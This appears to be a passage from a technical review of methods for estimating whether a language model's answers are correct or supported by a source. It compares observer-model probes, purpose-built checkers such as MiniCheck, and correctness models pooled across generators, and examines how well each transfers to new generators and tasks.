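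One way to test whether an auxiliary model judges content or form would be to change only one fact in a correct answer, for example replacing "20 fluid ounces" with "30". A model that checks content should lower its score. If the score barely moves, the model is relying on the question and the style of the answer, and it will miss fluent errors on topics the generator usually gets right. A larger auxiliary model, such as a correctness model fine-tuned on many generators' answers, might pass this test more often because it has learned more facts.

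## Experiments that read an answer through another model's hidden states

APRICOT has to retrain its encoder for every generator. A larger open model has already learned a great deal about language and facts, so it can serve as the auxiliary model with its weights unchanged. The user gives this *observer* the question, the generator's finished answer and any source text the answer was meant to follow. The observer processes them in one pass without generating text, and a classifier trained on graded answers takes its hidden states as input.

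The design works because a hidden state depends on all the text before it. Suppose a source gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the generator answers 1934. The observer computes its hidden state at "1934" from the source, the question and the start of the answer, so the mismatch can affect that state. An outside probe given only the question cannot detect this effect. A surrogate's token probabilities may reflect it, but each probability reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to a single number.

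The design also extends beyond text: *HalluWord* (2026) describes a single external vision-language model that checks the words of different generators' answers about images.

### Three levels of access, compared on the same answers

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, tested an observer next to two estimators that need more access. All three are random forests trained on graded answers, and they differ in their inputs:

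- The grey-box estimator uses summaries of the generator's token probabilities and entropies, 20 in total for free-text answers.
- The white-box estimator adds the generator's hidden states from a middle layer, at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer.
- The black-box estimator uses the same kinds of input as the white-box one, but takes all of them from an observer, which the paper calls a "tool LLM".

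The black-box estimator therefore combines the observer's hidden states with its token probabilities. A middle layer has thousands of entries per token, so the researchers first selected the 300 most closely related to correctness.

The generators were Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Gemma-7B was the observer for both LLaMA models, and LLaMA-2-7B was the observer for Gemma-7B. Each cell gives the AUROC of the grey-box, white-box and black-box estimators, in that order.

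| Task | Gemma-7B's answers | LLaMA-2-7B's answers | LLaMA-3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866, 0.882, 0.879 | 0.811, 0.897, 0.925 | 0.861, 0.874, 0.843 |
| CoQA | 0.737, 0.762, 0.737 | 0.667, 0.807, 0.848 | 0.737, 0.769, 0.745 |
| French-English translation | 0.829, 0.855, 0.863 | 0.724, 0.779, 0.792 | 0.724, 0.745, 0.700 |
| MMLU | 0.776, 0.833, 0.765 | 0.698, 0.719, 0.732 | 0.793, 0.830, 0.766 |

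Averaged over the twelve cases, the AUROC is 0.769 for the grey-box estimator, which uses the generator's probabilities, 0.813 for the white-box estimator, which adds the generator's hidden states, and 0.800 for the black-box estimator, which uses the observer. Losing all access to the generator's internals therefore lowered the average AUROC by only 0.013, but the effect differed greatly between generators. With Gemma-7B as the observer, the black-box estimator had a higher AUROC than the white-box one on all four tasks for LLaMA-2-7B and a lower AUROC on all four for LLaMA-3-8B. For LLaMA-3-8B, it also had a lower AUROC than the grey-box estimator on three tasks.

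Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B encodes better knowledge about the answers than LLaMA-2-7B. If so, the observer has an advantage because it is the more capable model, and that advantage should shrink or reverse as generators improve. Using a small open model to check a frontier model is closer to the LLaMA-3-8B case, and would probably work less well than it did there, because the main observers in this study were about as large as the generators.

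Another experiment varied the observer's size. Larger observers did better, but Gemma-2B still estimated LLaMA-2-7B's correctness better than the grey-box estimator did. This comparison was easy to win, since the grey-box estimator was weakest for this generator.

The three estimators had similar calibration. After rescaling, their average ECE on the three free-text tasks was 0.101 with the generator's probabilities, 0.086 with its hidden states and 0.091 with the observer. The paper's Brier scores are hard to reconcile with these figures. For LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA, the black-box estimator had an AUROC of 0.925 and an ECE of 0.043, but its listed Brier score is 0.334, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

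One of the paper's examples of a confident mistake may count as a mistake only because the answer key is incomplete. The question asks who had a number one hit in the 1970s with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero". LLaMA-2-7B answered Paper Lace, and the key lists Bo Donaldson and the Heywoods. The white-box estimator gave Paper Lace a score of 0.83 and the observer gave it 0.72, which the paper counts as misplaced confidence. But Paper Lace took the song to number one in Britain, so both estimators were arguably right.

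### The Grounding Probe, step by step

Many applications give the generator documents to work from (*retrieval-augmented generation*), but it can still add statements that the documents don't support. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built an observer to detect when this happens. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages in responses from six generators. The tasks are answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into text. A response counts as unsupported if it contains at least one marked passage.

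The observer processes the source, the question and the response. The researchers keep only the hidden states at the response's tokens, because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same prompt share all the earlier tokens. They average these states into one vector $\bar h$ and compute

$$\hat p_{\text{unsupported}} = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot W^{\top}\,\frac{\bar h-\mu}{s} + b\right).$$

Subtracting the training mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ puts every entry of the vector on the same scale. The vector has 2,048 to 5,120 entries, depending on the observer, and the matrix $W$ projects it onto the 512 directions along which the training responses vary most. A logistic regression fitted to 15,090 labelled responses then computes $\hat p_{\text{unsupported}}$ from the resulting 512 numbers. The confidence that a response is supported is $1-\hat p_{\text{unsupported}}$.

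Averaging the hidden states over the response worked much better than using the second-last token alone. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, the AUROC was 0.733 to 0.803 with averaging, depending on the observer, and 0.632 to 0.703 with the single token. An unsupported detail can appear anywhere in a long response, and the hidden states near the end may retain little information about it. The best layers were near the middle of the network, and using the last layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

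The reduction to 512 numbers guards against overfitting. Without it, one probe had a training AUROC of 0.9995, but the probes reached only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. A stronger penalty on the weights worked equally well, with test AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900, so the probe needs some form of regularization but not specifically this reduction.

### How well the probe works

The test set has 2,700 responses, 34.9% of them unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues compared the probe with three alternatives:

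- They prompted each observer to judge whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used its probability of "Yes" as the score.
- They ran the 770-million-parameter model from *MiniCheck* (2024), which its developers trained to judge whether a document supports a claim.
- They ran LettuceDetect, a text encoder trained on RAGTruth's annotations to mark unsupported spans.

F1, the second measure in the table, combines the share of unsupported responses that a method flags with the share of its flags that are right. It uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

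| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, blended with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

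Across the four observers, prompting gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the observer's verdict. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 15,090 labelled responses in the benchmark's own format, while the prompted observer had a single untuned prompt and no examples. The 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B is worse than chance, so the prompt didn't suit that model.

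LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same annotations as the probe. The probe on the 14B observer beat it by 0.030 in AUROC (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045) but had a lower F1. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that strong results from hidden states don't show that those states add anything to other available signals. That caution applies here because LettuceDetect, a text-only encoder, comes close to the probe.

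The blend, which weights LettuceDetect's score at 0.45 and the probe's at 0.55, is better evidence that the two methods detect different things. On summaries, the 14B probe had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with only 0.746 for LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect was slightly better on text written from structured data, where an unsupported value often differs visibly from the record. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. A blend with the 3B observer reached 0.915, so the larger observer adds little.

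The pooled AUROCs partly reflect differences between tasks and generators. The share of unsupported responses ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks, so an estimator that only recognised the task and output that task's average rate would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on this test set. The 14B probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when it is measured within each task and then averaged. Response length has a smaller effect. It has an AUROC of 0.664 by itself, but comparing only responses of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC to 0.881.

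The task rates also make one of the paper's checks puzzling. A probe on the last token before the response had a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.52. Rathmayr and colleagues expected a result near chance because that token comes before anything the probe has to judge. But the token's hidden state should encode which task the prompt sets, and if the training responses have similar task rates, knowing the task would be enough to give a much higher AUROC.

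### Generators that rarely make mistakes

The probe's fixed threshold works poorly for the generators that most resemble today's strong models. In RAGTruth, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 10.2% of GPT-3.5's are unsupported, compared with 38% to 56% for the four open generators. The 14B probe ranked GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's responses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, but its F1 was only about 0.40 for both.

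GPT-4, for example, has 42 unsupported responses out of 450. Suppose the probe flags 108 responses, including 30 of the 42. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of flagged and unsupported responses, so it is 60/150, or 0.40. The probe has caught most of the errors, but 78 of its 108 flags are false alarms. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but miss more errors. The user needs some graded responses from the generator to choose a sensible threshold.

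Leaving a generator out of the training data has less effect. When the researchers retrained the probe without one of the six generators, its AUROC on that generator's responses changed by at most about 0.02. All six generators date from 2023, so the result provides little evidence about generators with a very different style or much rarer errors.

The probe is far more sensitive to changes in the observer. It works only with the observer and layer it was trained on, and it also depends on the numerical precision of the observer's calculations. Rathmayr and colleagues trained with 16-bit numbers. When they accidentally trained and scored at different precisions during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Rounding numbers differently at each layer shifts the hidden states, and the probe's weights no longer fit them. Users who compress an open model to 8 or 4 bits, as many do to save memory,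 would have to extract the hidden states again and retrain the probe on the compressed version.

### Eighteen features and seven observers

Liu and colleagues probed a separate model in 2024. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) also did so in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, five months before *Grounding Probes*, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no such earlier work. *Grounding Probes* is new mainly in its simple recipe and its tests of the recipe's parts.

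A third earlier paper, *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024), applied fixed formulas to an observer's internals instead of training a classifier. The formulas used the hidden states, attention and token probabilities of Llama-2-7B. On RAGTruth summaries by four other generators, the best formula had an average AUROC of 0.583. The trained probes of Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. The test samples differ, but the gap suggests that an observer's internals are of limited use without a probe trained on graded answers.

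Singh and colleagues replaced the raw hidden states with eighteen hand-designed features. The most important ones concern *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the available tokens. For each head, one feature measures how much weight goes from the answer to the source, because a faithful answer should draw more on the source than an invented one. Another measures how widely the head spreads its weight. The other features include the size of the hidden states, the answer's perplexity and its word overlap with the source.

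The observers ranged eighteenfold in size, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B, but size made surprisingly little difference. After training on RAGTruth examples, the seven observers had AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837 on held-out RAGTruth responses, and the 0.5B model reached 0.825. Singh and colleagues highlight that their 3B LLaMA did better than the 8B version, but the difference was about half a percentage point or less and the paper gives no margin of error. These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of the Grounding Probe, because the two papers split the benchmark differently.

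The small spread is weaker evidence about observers than it seems, because some of the features don't come from the observer. One is the output of HHEM-2.1, a separate hallucination detector from Vectara. Two others, the length ratio and word overlap between answer and source, are computed directly from the text. All three are the same whichever observer the user picks, which makes the results more similar.

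According to the paper, the attention features account for more than 88% of the importance in one part of the classifier. But that figure is the total for hundreds of separate measurements, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy would fall without the detector's single score. Singh and colleagues don't report a test that leaves that score out.

The paper's table of results by generator can't show how the method performs on GPT-4 or any other particular generator. According to the limitations section, the processed data no longer recorded which generator wrote which response, so the table uses "synthetic groupings" of 377 responses each. The paper still presents these results as evidence that the method has no bias toward any generator.

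### Why MiniCheck wins one comparison and loses the other

The hardest test for Singh and colleagues was LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets that they kept out of training. The seven observers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) of 67.1% to 69.9%, 5.1 to 7.9 points below MiniCheck's 75.0%. They attribute the gap to the length of the sources. They had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters, whereas those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Several features reversed direction on the longer texts. Word overlap, for instance, falls when the source is longer, even if the answer is faithful. Singh and colleagues expect retraining on longer sources to reduce the gap to between one and three points, but they have not shown this.

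MiniCheck's training data were designed to teach a model to check claims against a source document. In one of the two procedures for creating the data, a language model splits a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document that includes all these sentences. Leaving out one sentence gives a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. Because the claim is the same in both cases, a model can't use its style to predict whether the document supports it. The final training set combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset. *MiniCheck* reports that the trained model matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at one four-hundredth of the cost.

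MiniCheck did much worse than the Grounding Probe on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.663 against at least 0.879, partly because the probe had learned from RAGTruth's own annotations and MiniCheck had not. MiniCheck is also designed to check one sentence at a time, and Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have given it whole responses. On LLM-AggreFact, where neither had trained on the test datasets, MiniCheck did better. An observer probe is therefore a good choice for someone with thousands of labelled responses from their own application. Without such labels, the evidence favours a purpose-built checker.

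### Support by a source and factual correctness

RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact measure whether a source supports an answer:

$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{source}, \text{question}, \text{answer}).$$

The probability that the source supports an answer differs from the probability that the answer is correct. If the source gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening, an answer that repeats it is supported but false. If the generator adds a true detail that the source doesn't mention, the answer is correct but partly unsupported. A probe trained to predict either support or correctness can be poor at predicting the other. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether answers to questions without a source were correct, and these probes had AUROCs of only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. The training setups differed in other ways too, but a clear performance gap remained after the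 researchers removed the largest of those differences.

A small observer can do well at checking support because everything it needs is in the text. It can notice that 1934 conflicts with 1932 without knowing anything about the bridge, by finding the relevant sentence and comparing two numbers, which even small language models learn to do. This fits the weak effect of observer size in both studies. The difference was 0.015 between observers of 3 and 14 billion parameters for the Grounding Probe, and 0.023 between 0.5 and 9 billion for Singh and colleagues.

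*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports a similar result on a harder version of the task, locating the token where an unsupported passage begins. It compares Mistral 7B's hidden states with those of SmolLM2, an observer with 1.7 billion parameters, on Mistral's answers to RAGTruth questions. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's and 0.005 for random scores. However, two of the five classifier types did better with Mistral's states, and the test contained only 57 tokens that begin an unsupported passage, so the result supports at most the conclusion that the two models' states work about equally well.

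Without a source, the observer can recognise a wrong year only if it has learned when the bridge opened. Observer size should therefore matter more, and two studies suggest that it does. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used observers with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA. They trained each probe on its own observer's answers, then applied it to other models' answers. For most generators, the largest observer gave the best estimates, even when the generator was itself one of the smaller observers. Small observers did worse on stronger generators' answers, although Mrykhin and Malykh still describe their performance as "reasonably competitive".

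*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports the same pattern for invented names, dates and other details in long answers. It tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as both generators and observers. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Larger observers did better throughout, and every observer's detector did worse on text from larger generators. The paper suggests this is because a small observer may lack the knowledge to verify a true statement by a larger model. Larger observers may also have done better partly because their detectors had more trainable parameters.

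Liu and colleagues' results complicate this account a little. Their observers had the passage for CoQA questions but no source for TriviaQA questions, yet AUROCs were lower on CoQA for every generator. Errors can still be hard to detect with a source, because the generator had the same source and has already avoided the obvious mistakes. The grading rule, which counts overlapping words, may also be less reliable for CoQA's longer answers, so comparing the two datasets can't isolate the effect of the source.

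A cleaner test would score the same responses with and without the source. If a Grounding Probe lost most of its accuracy without the source, it would have to be comparing the response with the source, but if it lost little, it would be relying on the topic or on wording that tends to accompany unsupported statements. Neither Rathmayr and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report such a test.

The success of small observers that are given a source is therefore not evidence that they can check a frontier model's facts without one. In the two studies without sources, the strongest generators were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are not frontier models. An observer could also reach a respectable AUROC on a frontier model's answers just by recognising difficult topics, as question-only probes can.

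A user can sometimes avoid the problem by searching for documents after the generator has answered and checking the answer against them. The observer then needs less knowledge, but the estimate depends on whether the search finds the right passage and whether that passage is true. This method also takes many more checks. The *MiniCheck* paper gives the example of 110- to 150-word biographies that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

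## Tests of whether an estimator carries over to new generators and new tasks

Most of the trained estimators so far learned from one generator's graded answers to one set of questions. Both can change in use, such as when a developer retires a model and its customers move to the successor, or when users start asking about a new subject. There is much better evidence that an estimator still works with a new generator on familiar questions than that it still works on a different set of questions.

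Some earlier results suggest that estimators carry over better to new generators than to new datasets. The estimators from Pedapati et al. and Rathmayr et al. lost little AUROC on new generators, whereas the question-only probes from Zhu et al. transferred poorly between datasets. Mbacke et al. name the need to train a classifier for each dataset as a main limitation of their method.

### A thousand graded answers and a judge from another family

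In an early test from 2024, Kapoor and colleagues graded answers from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and compared three ways of learning from the grades. The simplest was a probe, here a small neural network on the model's frozen last-layer states. The second, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), also changes the states by adding the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$ and training only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank of 8 used here, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. The third method combined LoRA with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, and trained the probability of the reply.

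On multiple-choice MMLU, a probe on the frozen states was enough to beat the untrained baselines. On a version of MMLU with written-out answers, LoRA with the prompt did clearly better than the probe. A thousand graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. A penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's reduced calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8% and hardly changed AUROC.

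The adapted models handled moderate changes in the questions. They did about as well on social science, which was almost absent from the training data, as on other subjects. When trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on written answers, they even beat a probe trained on written answers. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer well to written answers.

Surprisingly, Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the probe trained on the generator's own frozen states. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably not specific to a model. But Mistral 7B is the stronger model, and it may have ranked the answers better because it encodes more of the right ones. In that case, LLaMA-2 7B could still have information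 about its own answers that other models lack.

### Two large models predict each other's correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, addressed this with a swap experiment. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as correctness models for MMLU, training each model once on its own graded answers and once on the other's. The two networks have the same number of layers and the same hidden size, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. In one condition the correctness model received only the question, and in the other it also received the generator's full response. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the correctness model's right-or-wrong predictions, then AUROC.

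| Generator | Correctness model | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6%, 0.747 | 80.7%, 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 0.753 | 84.4%, 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8%, 0.732 | 84.4%, 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1%, 0.763 | 84.6%, 0.838 |

With the responses hidden, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. The accuracies in that column are not very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting "correct" would have done just as well. On AUROC, a more informative measure, Qwen led by 0.006 on Llama's answers and by 0.031 on Qwen's own answers, which could reflect a slight advantage in predicting one's own correctness.

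With the responses visible, that pattern reversed, and Qwen led by 0.087 on Llama's answers but only 0.054 on its own. If self-knowledge gave a consistent advantage, Qwen's lead would be larger on its own answers in both conditions. A simpler explanation is that Qwen encodes more of the correct answers, which helps once there is an answer to check. An experiment without fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation. Among five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, with AUROCs of 0.794 to 0.844, and it scored lowest on its own answers.

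The swap experiment compares what fine-tuned models output when asked about correctness. The generator's hidden states could still contain information that these outputs don't reflect.

### One estimator for eight generators

If self-knowledge contributes so little, one correctness model can work for many generators. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight generators with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using about 10,000 answers from each. The prompt included the generator's name. For comparison, they fine-tuned eight more copies of Qwen3-8B, each on one generator's answers. All the generators answered the same questions, and none of the test questions were used to fine-tune the correctness models.

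The pooled model was better for all eight generators. On average, its accuracy was 2.22 percentage points higher and its AUROC was 0.866 instead of 0.825, a gain of 0.041. The results for Gemma3-27B show the largest gain in accuracy:

| Estimator for Gemma3-27B's answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, probability of "yes" | 78.9% | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated confidence | 80.7% | 0.166 | 0.725 |
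| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar graded answers | 83.3% | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Gemma3-27B's record | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight records | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| The same, recalibrated | 83.6% | 0.016 | 0.865 |

Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so the model trained on its record alone was hardly more accurate than always guessing "correct", although its ranking was far better than chance. Putting five graded examples in the prompt helped the larger Qwen3-32B a good deal, but its scores stayed poorly calibrated. Pooling also raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.869 to 0.901 and helped on Spider, a benchmark where the generator writes database queries.

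Part of the advantage comes from longer training. The pooled model took as many training steps as the eight separate models combined. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of model until they stopped improving, the separate model for Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894 and the pooled one from 0.890 to 0.912. The gap shrank by nearly half, from 0.033 to 0.018, but the other generators' records still helped.

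The pooled model carried over to two generators left out of its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a correctness model trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.877 and 0.876. ECE stayed below 0.03 for both generators. A user could therefore have skipped grading about 10,000 answers per generator without lowering AUROC.

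This result covers only familiar questions and fairly ordinary generators. Both new generators answered MMLU questions like those in the training data, and Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as one of the original eight generators. Qwen3-32B, the stronger of the two, also left less room for improvement because its own untrained estimate already reached 0.861. A frontier generator would be a harder test if its few remaining errors were on questions that require knowledge an 8-billion-parameter model lacks.

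### Why pooling records helps

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out what the correctness models use. The AUROCs here are for Llama3.1-8B's answers on MMLU.

| Input | Trained on one record | Trained on eight records | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.046 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.042 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.033 |

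Each addition to the input helps. The answer letter lets the correctness model compare the answer with what it encodes about the subject. Xiao and colleagues attribute the further gain from the full response to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". Phrasing can't be the only reason, because responses to mathematics questions often contain more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, in which a mistake may be visible.

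Pooling results across generators helps even when the auxiliary model sees only the question, and the gain does not grow when it sees more. This suggests that pooling mainly improves the estimate of which kinds of question language models get wrong. As with APRICOT's cluster targets, the average of several results is less noisy than a single result. Because generators share errors, averaging reduces the noise less than it would if their results were independent, but the shared errors also make one generator's record informative about another.

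Pooling may also help by showing the correctness model different answers to the same question. If a question appears in the training data with only one answer, the model can fit the label by associating it with the question. But if six generators correctly choose B and two incorrectly choose C, the question alone no longer determines the label, and the model has to use the answer. Adding the answer letter raised accuracy by 7 points in the pooled model and 4 points in the single-record model, which fits this explanation. However, it raised AUROC by about the same amount in both, so the AUROC results don't support it.

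The generator's identity mattered little. When Xiao and colleagues removed the generator's name from the pooled model's prompt, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of the model trained on one generator's record. From each response, they included only the chosen letter, so that the correctness model could not identify the generator from its writing style. The patterns that carried over were mostly common to all eight generators. A generator with an unusual weakness, such as poor results in one language, would benefit less from the others' records.

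### Describing a new generator by a hundred questions

Instead of ignoring the new generator's identity, an estimator can use the generator's results on a short test. In the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the new generator answers about 100 reference questions, and its successes and failures form its profile. A *generic assessor*, trained on the full records of older generators, uses this profile and features of a new question to predict, before the generator answers, whether it will succeed.

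In the version that most often worked best, the features were the similarities between the embeddings of the new question and each reference question. The assessor can then learn rules such as lowering the score when the generator failed the reference questions most like the new one. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as any of the more elaborate selection methods.

Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately made the test of new generators hard. On a collection of 37,529 reasoning questions, they trained the assessor on OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. On a smaller collection, they tested it on Claude and Llama models after training it on neither family. When the test questions came from the same mix as the training questions, the generic assessor ranked them only slightly worse than assessors trained for each new generator. The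 specific assessors needed about 26,000 graded answers per generator on the larger collection, compared with 100 for the profile.

Results were much worse when the researchers held out a whole type of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. AUROC fell sharply on most of these tests, in some cases to below 0.4. The specific assessors also did worse, even though they were trained on the full record of the generator under test, so the main problem was the unfamiliar questions rather than an unfamiliar generator.

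Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the success of current models may simply be hard to predict on new kinds of question. The choice of features probably also contributes to the difficulty. In the *General Scales* study, predictors that used ratings of what a question demands held up much better on new benchmarks than predictors that used word vectors.

### Lost calibration and lost ranking

A change of questions can damage an estimator in two ways, and only one of them is cheap to repair. Xiao and colleagues applied their pooled model, trained only on MMLU, to Llama3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA:

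| Estimator for Llama3.1-8B's trivia answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its TriviaQA record | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Trained on eight MMLU records | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.031 | 0.896 |
| Trained on eight TriviaQA records | 0.029 | 0.905 |

The MMLU model ranked the trivia answers as well as a model trained on them, but its scores were off by about ten percentage points on average. Recalibration with 5% of the new dataset, roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of that error. Recalibration fits a smooth curve that maps the old scores to the observed frequency of correct answers, and it leaves the correctness model unchanged.

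An invented example shows the limits of this repair. Suppose an estimator scores half the answers in a new dataset at 0.6 and the other half at 0.9. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second are correct, the user can relabel 0.6 as 0.4 and 0.9 as 0.8, which calibrates the scores and leaves AUROC at 0.71. But if 60% of both groups are correct, the best relabelling gives every answer 0.6. This brings ECE to zero, but the scores no longer rank the answers. If the higher-scoring group is less accurate, no rescaling that preserves the order can correct the ranking.

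Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a classifier that scores every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Its AUROC is 1, and it needs only recalibration. A user who moves an estimator to new questions should therefore grade enough answers to measure both AUROC and ECE.

Recalibration helps little when calibration is already good. Xiao and colleagues tried seven recalibration methods on TriviaQA with correctness models trained for that dataset. The best reduced ECE by less than 0.003 on average, and one popular method, Platt scaling, increased it by 0.013.

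The move from MMLU to TriviaQA is also a favourable case for transfer, because both test factual knowledge and the correctness model can recognise many of the answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained on both datasets together, AUROC rose slightly on each, so mixed training data is a sensible precaution if the questions may vary.

### New questions for a probe on the generator's own states

White-box access does not ensure that an estimator carries over to new questions. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, tested self-probes on Gemma-3-4B. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The questions came from nine medical collections, including exams, drug queries and patient forums, and from five reading-comprehension datasets.

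On the medical questions, the average AUROC was 0.624 when training and test questions came from the same collection and 0.558 when they came from different ones. On reading comprehension, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. The medical probes lost more than half of their margin over chance and the reading-comprehension probes lost about a fifth, although the absolute drops were similar. Results for individual pairs of medical collections ranged from 0.378 to 0.808. The extremes are unreliable because three of the patient collections had only eight to ten wrong answers in the test data.

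Training on several sources recovered much of the lost performance. A probe trained on eight medical collections scored 0.627 on the ninth, close to the 0.637 of a probe trained on the ninth itself with the same procedure. For reading comprehension, the corresponding scores were 0.763 and 0.759.

Restricting the probe to 250 of the 2,560 entries in the hidden state improved transfer further, to as much as 0.689 and 0.807. How the entries were chosen mattered less than how many were used, since random choices averaged 0.678 and 0.788. With fewer weights to fit, the probe is less able to learn the quirks of its training collections. But transfer fails if the input is cut too far. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained a nonlinear probe on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The probe still transferred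 when its input was reduced from 2,304 dimensions to 256, but transfer dropped sharply below that and disappeared at 16.

None of this helped when the task changed. Probes trained on medical questions had an average AUROC of 0.500 on reading comprehension, and those trained on reading comprehension had 0.489 on medical questions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. A linear probe scores a hidden state by its position along the weight vector $w$. If the hidden states for right and wrong answers on a new task differ on average by a vector $u$, the probe's average scores for the two groups differ by $w \cdot u$, which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. The paper found that the directions for different types of task are nearly perpendicular. In that case the hidden states may still contain the information, but the old probe can't extract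 it, even after recalibration.

Datasets differ in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested three of these differences separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four open models to judge supplied answers to medical exam questions. Testing on new medical specialties lowered AUROC by about 0.03. Rewriting the questions as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other, and question format did not explain the loss. The probes seem to depend partly on how a dataset was built, perhaps on how its wrong options were written.

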